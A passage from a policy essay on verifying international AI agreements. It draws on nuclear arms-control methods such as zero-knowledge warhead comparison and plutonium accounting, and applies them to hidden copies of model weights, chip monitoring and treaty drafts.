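The teams in Jülich used cryptographic hashes, which are also used for model weights, to protect photographs and camera footage from tampering. They computed the hashes and read the values aloud to colleagues in the inspectors' office. At one point the inspectors asked the hosts to copy files onto a storage device the inspectors had brought, and the hosts plugged it into the secured terminal. The organisers documented this as a serious breach because it endangered the terminal's software. In a building that held model weights, the same lapse could let someone copy the weights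 and take them away.

The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting in advance, and many participants did not know the procedures well. Real inspectors would have more training, but a real warhead owner might cause confusion on purpose.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A system with an information barrier must measure secret information before hiding it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a method that would never record the secret information. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

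The method can be explained with marbles. A prover has two bags and wants to show that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. The verifier chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. The prover then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the verifier counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but he can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

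The version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) replaces the marbles with neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead and forms bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally give away the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly puts bubbles in each detector beforehand. If an empty beam would produce N bubbles and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for R, the owner preloads N − R. An item that produces I bubbles then brings the total to

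(N − R) + I,

which is N if the item matches the reference.

For example, if N is 1,200 and R is 500, the owner preloads 700. A matching warhead brings the total in every detector to about 1,200, whatever the warhead's design, so the inspector learns only that it matched. A fake that lets through 650 brings the total to 1,350. Random variation is about √1,200, or 35, so an excess of 150 is easy to see.

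The owner could try to cheat by preparing preloads that match the fakes. The inspector therefore decides at random which preloaded detectors to use with which item, including the reference. Suppose the owner presents one genuine reference and n − 1 identical fakes, with preloads to match. The random assignment puts every preload with the right item with probability 1/n. Otherwise at least one pair is wrong, and the test misses it with some probability β. The chance of getting away with it is therefore at most

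1/n + (1 − 1/n)β.

With ten items and β at 10%, this is 19%. A second round with fresh preloads and a new random assignment would reduce it to about 4%.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of five-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes. When the patterns matched, the totals varied only as much as chance would predict. The test clearly detected when left and right were swapped, when a steel cube was added and when one was missing. The result was less decisive when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, a difference that an identical object would produce by chance about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used one angle and one neutron energy, and the researchers say that tests on nuclear material are still needed.

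A later experiment compared objects by the neutron energies that particular isotopes absorb. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports that this method can detect differences in both shape and isotopes with less than an hour of measurement at a facility like the one used in the experiment.

Neither experiment solves the initialization problem. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a review of the method at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that every item could pass if all were equally empty. The inspectors therefore need one warhead that they already trust. They could pick one from a deployed missile, since a state presumably wouldn't arm its missiles with dummies, and then keep it under continuous custody. The Sandia reviewers valued the inspector's last-minute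 choice of detectors more than the comparison with cryptography, and that choice could also be useful with other equipment.

### South Africa's bombs

All these exercises began with a declared warhead, so they did not test how to find undeclared ones. Shea's *On Creating the TPNW Verification System* lists access to secret locations where warheads might be hidden as one of the most difficult challenges of complete nuclear disarmament.

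South Africa is the best test so far of verifying dismantlement. The IAEA reported on the completeness of the country's nuclear inventory in September 1992, before the public knew it had built nuclear weapons. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built a small nuclear arsenal and dismantled it, so the IAEA had to reconstruct the weapons programme after the weapons were gone.

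Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency worked in South Africa from April to August 1993. According to South African History Online, officials gave them thousands of pages of documents, but the government had destroyed many of the programme's records, which made the accounting harder. In August 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled six bombs and an unfinished seventh. It could report only that it had found no indication of anything left over.

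Suspicion continued. In February 1995 a British MP asked the government to request an investigation into whether South Africa had hidden warheads from the inspectors. According to Hansard (1995), the minister replied that the agency had confirmed the country's status and that Britain had no plans to request another investigation. That October a book claimed that South Africa had made 24 bombs, not six. President Nelson Mandela rejected the claim, according to South African History Online's *A book claims that SA’s Nuclear weapons programme has continued since 1993*.

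The inspectors could test such claims because bombs need enriched uranium. They could estimate how much the country had produced and compare this with what remained, and eighteen extra bombs would have left a large gap. *South Africa* (2023), a note from the time, reports that the country also said it had destroyed the programme's drawings and computer software. Comparing uranium quantities could not test that claim, because an engineer could have kept the software on a disk at home without affecting the amount of uranium.

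### How exact plutonium accounts are

A nuclear plant submits a list of all its material, with the type, quantity, form and location of each item. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the IAEA combines these lists with its own measurements into a material balance. In its simplest form, the unexplained difference is

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

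The difference between the recorded stock and the measured stock is almost never zero. Measurements have errors, and some material sticks in pipes or goes out with the waste. In 1996 the US government published its plutonium accounts for the previous fifty years, and the stock it could find was about 2.8 tonnes less than its records showed. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, so by that measure the gap was equivalent to about 350 bombs. Poor early records and measurement errors could explain all of it, but the accounts alone couldn't prove that nobody had taken any.

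Even so, the accounts put a limit on how much could be missing. The United States had acquired about 111 tonnes, so the gap was 2.5% of that. A rival that trusted the production figure could plan for a hidden stock of up to a few tonnes.

Secret production removes that assurance. Iraq ran part of its covert weapons programme close to sites that inspectors were visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). In 1992, IAEA investigations revealed that North Korea was concealing how much nuclear material it had produced. Investigators can sometimes discover such concealment because plutonium and reactor waste contain physical traces of when they were processed.

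### What carries over to model weights

| Nuclear method | Counterpart for weights | How well it carries over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template match behind an information barrier | Hash check inside sealed hardware | Very well, since the comparison is exact |
| Trusted reference warhead | Running the file and comparing it with the public service | Well, unless the model was secret |
| Tags, seals and cameras | The same, on drives and cabinets | Well, but a gap is harder to repair |
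| Radiation detectors at the exits | Searches for storage devices | Badly |
| Material accounts | A count of copies | Only for copies that someone recorded |
| Monitored store | None after deletion | Not at all |

A hash check corresponds to a template match, and the sealed hardware described earlier would serve as the information barrier. The hardware could hash the state's file and show the inspectors a green light if the result matches the registered value. Identical files always have the same hash, so the inspectors would not need to repeat the test or allow for noise, as they would with neutron counts, which vary by chance.

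The initialization problem is also easier for a model that the public has used, because inspectors can compare the file's outputs with those of the public service, as in the witnessed deletion described earlier. Inspectors have no public service to compare against for a secret military model, so the state could register the hash of a weaker model and destroy that one in front of them.

Seals and cameras work as well on a cabinet of drives as on a container of plutonium. But a lapse like the one in Jülich would do more lasting harm with drives, because no later measurement can show whether somebody copied one.

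Model weights are also harder to stop at an exit than nuclear material. The radiation monitor in Jülich could detect 50 grams of lightly shielded plutonium on anyone who walked through it, but a memory card emits no radiation to detect. Radiation measurements also help inspectors confirm that a container holds no nuclear material. In a 2023 experiment at Menzingen, Switzerland, the UN's disarmament research institute confirmed this for one container and detected an anomaly in another that held depleted uranium (UNIDIR, 2023). To show that a room contains no copy of a model, inspectors would have to find and read every storage device in it.

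The greatest difference between dismantling a warhead and deleting model weights is that dismantlement leaves material to count. If a warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium, 4 kilograms remain afterwards, and inspectors can return to the store for decades to check that the state hasn't reused it. If some is missing, the total is too low. Deletion leaves no material behind, so the inspectors' count of declared copies would reach zero even if an official still had a copy on a drive in a safe.

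### For and against the nuclear analogy

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the most detailed case for learning from nuclear treaties. He finds that the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. States also accepted very intrusive measures, including inspections of missile bases. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI treaties would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. He recommends starting with a limited system, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

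That argument concerns large training runs on specialised chips. Chips resemble uranium in that they are scarce and few companies can make them. Baker notes that nuclear materials are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Model weights have neither property, so his conclusion doesn't extend to stored copies of a model.

Krawec asks more narrowly which of 24 IAEA tools might work for AI. A shared database of public information, like the one the agency's analysts use, could be built soon because it needs nobody's permission. Compulsory hardware inventories are much less feasible until some authority can demand them. An inventory could list storage devices but would not show what was on them. Krawec also reports that critics have often dismissed the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because of differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states.

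In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. They favour continuous monitoring of computing, with inspections when something looks wrong. They also identify three weak points in the comparison between AI and arms control. The same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors have to judge capabilities instead of looking for a banned substance. AI companies may pay senior engineers several times what an inspector earns. The technology also changes so fast that inspection rules would need constant revision.

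Better funding and frequent revision could reduce the last two problems. Neither would help with copying, which isn't one of the three because the proposal is mainly about monitoring computing. A treaty on model weights could use nuclear-style seals, cameras and comparisons for the copies a state declares. For undeclared copies, it could apply nuclear-style accounting only to the chips needed to run them.

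## Analyses of what can be controlled once weights exist

If a state may have hidden a copy of the weights, a rival can still try to limit what the state does with it by tracking the state's chips. How well this works depends on how many chips it takes to run the copy. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre for months, while running the finished model takes one or two servers.

### Training and running compared

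Suppose the state trained its one-terabyte model with 5 × 10^26 operations, a larger run than in the earlier example of retraining. If it used n chips that each completed s useful operations a second, a run of C operations took

t = C / (n × s).

With 100,000 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, t is 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, according to Scher and colleagues. The chips alone would use 70 megawatts for almost five months, and the power lines that such a site needs are visible in satellite images. If a rival's intelligence service had a 5% chance each week of noticing the run, it would have about a 65% chance of noticing it before it ended.

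Running the model takes much less hardware than training it. Two servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, enough for the weights and 280 gigabytes of working data. A single server with eight newer 141-gigabyte chips can also hold the weights. The table compares the training run with one copy on 16 H100s and with a thousand such copies.

| | Training run | One copy | A thousand copies |
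| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 100,000 | 16 | 16,000 |
| Time before the model is usable | 145 days | Minutes | Minutes |
| Power for the chips | 70 megawatts | 11 kilowatts | 11 megawatts |

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A state could make its training less conspicuous by using fewer chips, but a run that takes four years on 10,000 chips would take forty on 1,000.

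The state could instead spread the 100,000 chips over many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will soon reduce efficiency only slightly, so inspectors would have to monitor small data centres too. But the state would still have to obtain all the chips.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event that can leave evidence before the model is complete. He writes that monitors who discover a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the finished model have provided "information, not a warning".

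The warning may also be much shorter than 145 days. On 100,000 chips, a run takes about seven hours to pass the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Inspectors who arrived on the hundredth day could still stop the state from finishing the model, but the state would already have a checkpoint with two-thirds of the training done.

### What chips still limit

A state that wanted its hidden model to do the work of a large research institute, or to serve an army, would need to run many copies at once. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for every token needs about 10^12 operations per token. At the useful speed assumed above, 16 chips could process about 6,400 tokens a second, and 16,000 chips about 6.4 million. Real speeds would probably be lower, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory.

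Inspectors can track chips because so few factories make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft treaty, Scher (2025) speculates that about three factories make all the main processing parts of AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record everything that leaves. Unlike weights, which don't wear out, AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret cluster would shrink unless the state could replace its chips from the monitored supply.

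The rival would also need to know that the declared chips weren't running the hidden model. In a well-known proposal, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links would severely slow a large training run, which needs constant heavy traffic between groups, but the method deliberately permits running a model, which needs very little. The proposal therefore wouldn't help the rival here, because a hidden copy that fits on 16 chips would run normally inside one group.

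Inspectors could instead use trusted chips to recompute a random sample of the declared work. An operator that had secretly run a different model would have to explain why the results didn't match, or why some chip time was unaccounted for. If inspectors had no reliable way to check, Scher and colleagues' draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stayed off. This would stop a hidden copy from running on those chips, but it would also stop all legitimate use of them.

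### Where chip controls fail

Some dangerous uses need only a few copies of a model. Two servers that together process 6,400 tokens a second could handle about 550 million tokens a day. That might be enough for a small team using the model to find flaws in a rival's computer networks or to help design a weapon. The team would gain little from a thousand more copies, so a limit on large-scale use would hardly affect it.

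Scher and colleagues' draft would leave this hardware unmonitored. It requires inspection only of clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, and two H100 servers are exactly at that limit. The researchers chose the figure partly because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, and partly because even smaller clusters would be harder to find. The threshold is sensible for training, but an unmonitored cluster could still hold a complete frontier model.

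They say that the limit might have to come down to eight H100s, the figure Scher also used in his talk. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the one-terabyte file. But if that file stores 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a four-bit version would take 250 gigabytes and fit on four chips. A limit low enough to exclude every compressed copy would apply to many more universities and small companies, and inspectors would have to look for clusters that are even easier to hide.

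Smaller models make the problem worse. Ho and colleagues estimated that training was becoming roughly three times more efficient each year. Scher and colleagues warn that if this pace continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them.

Chips that have already escaped monitoring are a more immediate weakness. The same researchers estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At 16 chips per copy, 100,000 could run 6,250 copies of the model. Scher also worries that governments would set chips aside once an agreement looked likely, before inspectors came to count them. Inspectors would have the same difficulty with undeclared chips as with undeclared drives, although a cluster in use at least needs electricity, cooling and staff.

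### How the value of a retained copy changes

An old model loses value while developers keep building better ones. The gap between the best models and the best ones with published weights gives a rough idea of how quickly, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that this gap averaged about three months. If it stayed that short, a state that secretly kept a copy of today's best public model would soon have little that its rivals couldn't download.

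Three months is an average across general tests, so a model with an unusual skill, such as hacking, might stay ahead for longer. An unreleased model could also start well ahead of the public ones. Scher and colleagues give a figure of similar scale for a different comparison. They think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

A freeze changes this completely. If rivals would normally need L months to match the model and the freeze lasts D months, the hidden copy stays ahead for about

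D + L

months, provided that the freeze holds back everyone else. A lead of six months at the start of a ten-year freeze becomes a lead of ten and a half years.

Better training methods might shorten that lead. The run of 5 × 10^26 operations was 500 times larger than the draft treaty allows, so if the computing needed to train such a model fell threefold each year, other parties could legally match it after about 5.7 years. But if the draft's restrictions on research worked, they would slow that fall, and a copy that somebody had kept would stay valuable for longer.

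The cheating state's advantage would be greatest if the agreement collapsed. It could start using its copy the same day, while an honest state that had kept its data and code would need 145 days and 100,000 available chips to rebuild the model. If the model was good at AI research, the cheating state could use those months to work on a better one, and might already have used a few unmonitored chips to look for improved methods during the freeze.

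The parties can remove this advantage by letting everyone keep using existing models, because a secret copy of a permitted model is worth little. This works only for models the parties are willing to leave in use. A state that gave up a uniquely dangerous model would have to worry throughout the freeze that its rival had kept a similar one.

### Stopping before the training run

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling who runs it afterwards takes more intrusive inspections. In the talk, Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and he would brake early because nobody knows where the edge is.

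Even with an early halt, the rival must still make sure that no secret training run is under way, but a run of that size leaves far more evidence than a drive in an official's safe. The researchers acknowledge that the halt has large drawbacks. Everyone would forgo the benefits of better models, and the United States would give up its lead. Since no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, governments would also have to ban many harmless models to be sure of stopping a dangerous one.

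The approach may also come too late. Scher said in August 2025 that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. Claude Mythos followed eight months later. It is a matter of judgement whether its hacking abilities make it dangerous enough to need a treaty, but negotiators can no longer assume that all existing models are safe to leave in use.

### What treaty drafts say about existing models

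None of the fifteen articles in Scher and colleagues' draft requires anyone to delete weights. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people using these models because many of them have published weights.

The draft instead limits further training. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 operations. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing this limit against a small cluster. At the speed the researchers assume, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach it in about 73 days. Those chips don't have enough memory to retrain every weight of a one-terabyte model, but they could retrain a smaller model, and perhaps train an adapter for the large one.

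The draft treaty's rules for chips are much stricter than its rules for weights. A party must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors must treat even a broken chip as working until they have certified its destruction. The draft has no similar certificate for a destroyed model. A party that discovers an illegal training run must report and halt it, but the draft doesn't specify what should happen to the checkpoints. The treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints of monitored runs, including the finished model, so inspectors would have to account for copies there too.

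A state that wants to leave the agreement must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The draft gives chipmaking equipment as an example of such an asset. Weights might also count, but a state could argue that they don't. As a last resort, other parties may attack AI hardware. Bombing a data centre would stop the model from running there but wouldn't affect a backup kept elsewhere.

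The researchers also outline a more gradual approach, in which the United States and China would first tell each other in confidence what their most important AI systems can do, which hardware they use and where the data centres are, but would not share the weights. Daley considers an even weaker agreement, in which both countries would have to declare large training runs in advance but could continue them under monitoring. This would give each side some warning about the other's next model but would not restrict existing models.

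### Guarding the weights or checking the computing

Some agreements would have to cover models already in use, for example by requiring a developer to run them only with certain safeguards. Inspectors would then need to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring the centre closely. They list securing weights among the measures that need to start early, because the necessary research will take years.

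This plan needs a chain of custody that begins with the first checkpoint, so it would suit a model that two rivals agreed to supervise before training began. For the model in the running example, which the state trained alone, it could only prevent further copying.

Baker and colleagues would have verifiers establish which models, data and code the chips used, and then test whether these follow the rules. Weights are therefore one input to a computation that verifiers check. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence:

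- security features built into the chips;
- devices that record traffic between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The last three could be ready soonest, because they need little new technology. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan would need special monitoring equipment in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides had checked.

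Six layers give much better protection against a large secret project than against a single hidden file. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have about a 66% chance. Those chances might be independent in a project with hundreds of staff. But if only two loyal people knew about a drive hidden in a safe, all three methods would depend on them, and the combined chance could be little better than 30%. The technical layers would not detect the file until someone loaded it onto a monitored chip.

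Daley warns that more monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Records of chip use could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. If a state fears this exposure, it will restrict the data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement can then use the uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

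He gives the example of the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its figure by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by technical calculation. Negotiators on AI would have to decide how much doubt about hidden copies they could accept, even if they had better sensors.

### Open release and the incentive to race

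Publishing the weights removes the need to prove non-transfer, because the developer no longer claims it. Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders study a model and prevents a few companies or governments from controlling the technology. Publication also removes the advantage of keeping a secret copy, because anyone can get one.

Published weights cannot be recalled, even if somebody later discovers that the model can help make a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues recommend that the United States and China agree on standards for published weights, covering biological and similar risks. Developers would have to apply those standards before release, because afterwards governments could only limit the chips available to run or modify the model.

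Some writers on AI safety worry that the opposite policy, very strong security, makes racing more attractive. A company gains less from being first if it expects a rival to steal its model, so preventing theft makes its lead last longer and gives it more reason to hurry. Daley similarly argues that a country that expects a lasting, decisive advantage from its lead has little reason to accept treaty monitoring that would warn its rivals.

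When security is weak, each theft gives another competitor in the race a frontier model without the cost of training it, and criminals could steal the same weights. An agreement could reduce the conflict between securing weights and slowing the race if rivals both secured the weights jointly and limited further training. Without such limits, better security could help the leading developer stay ahead without slowing it down.
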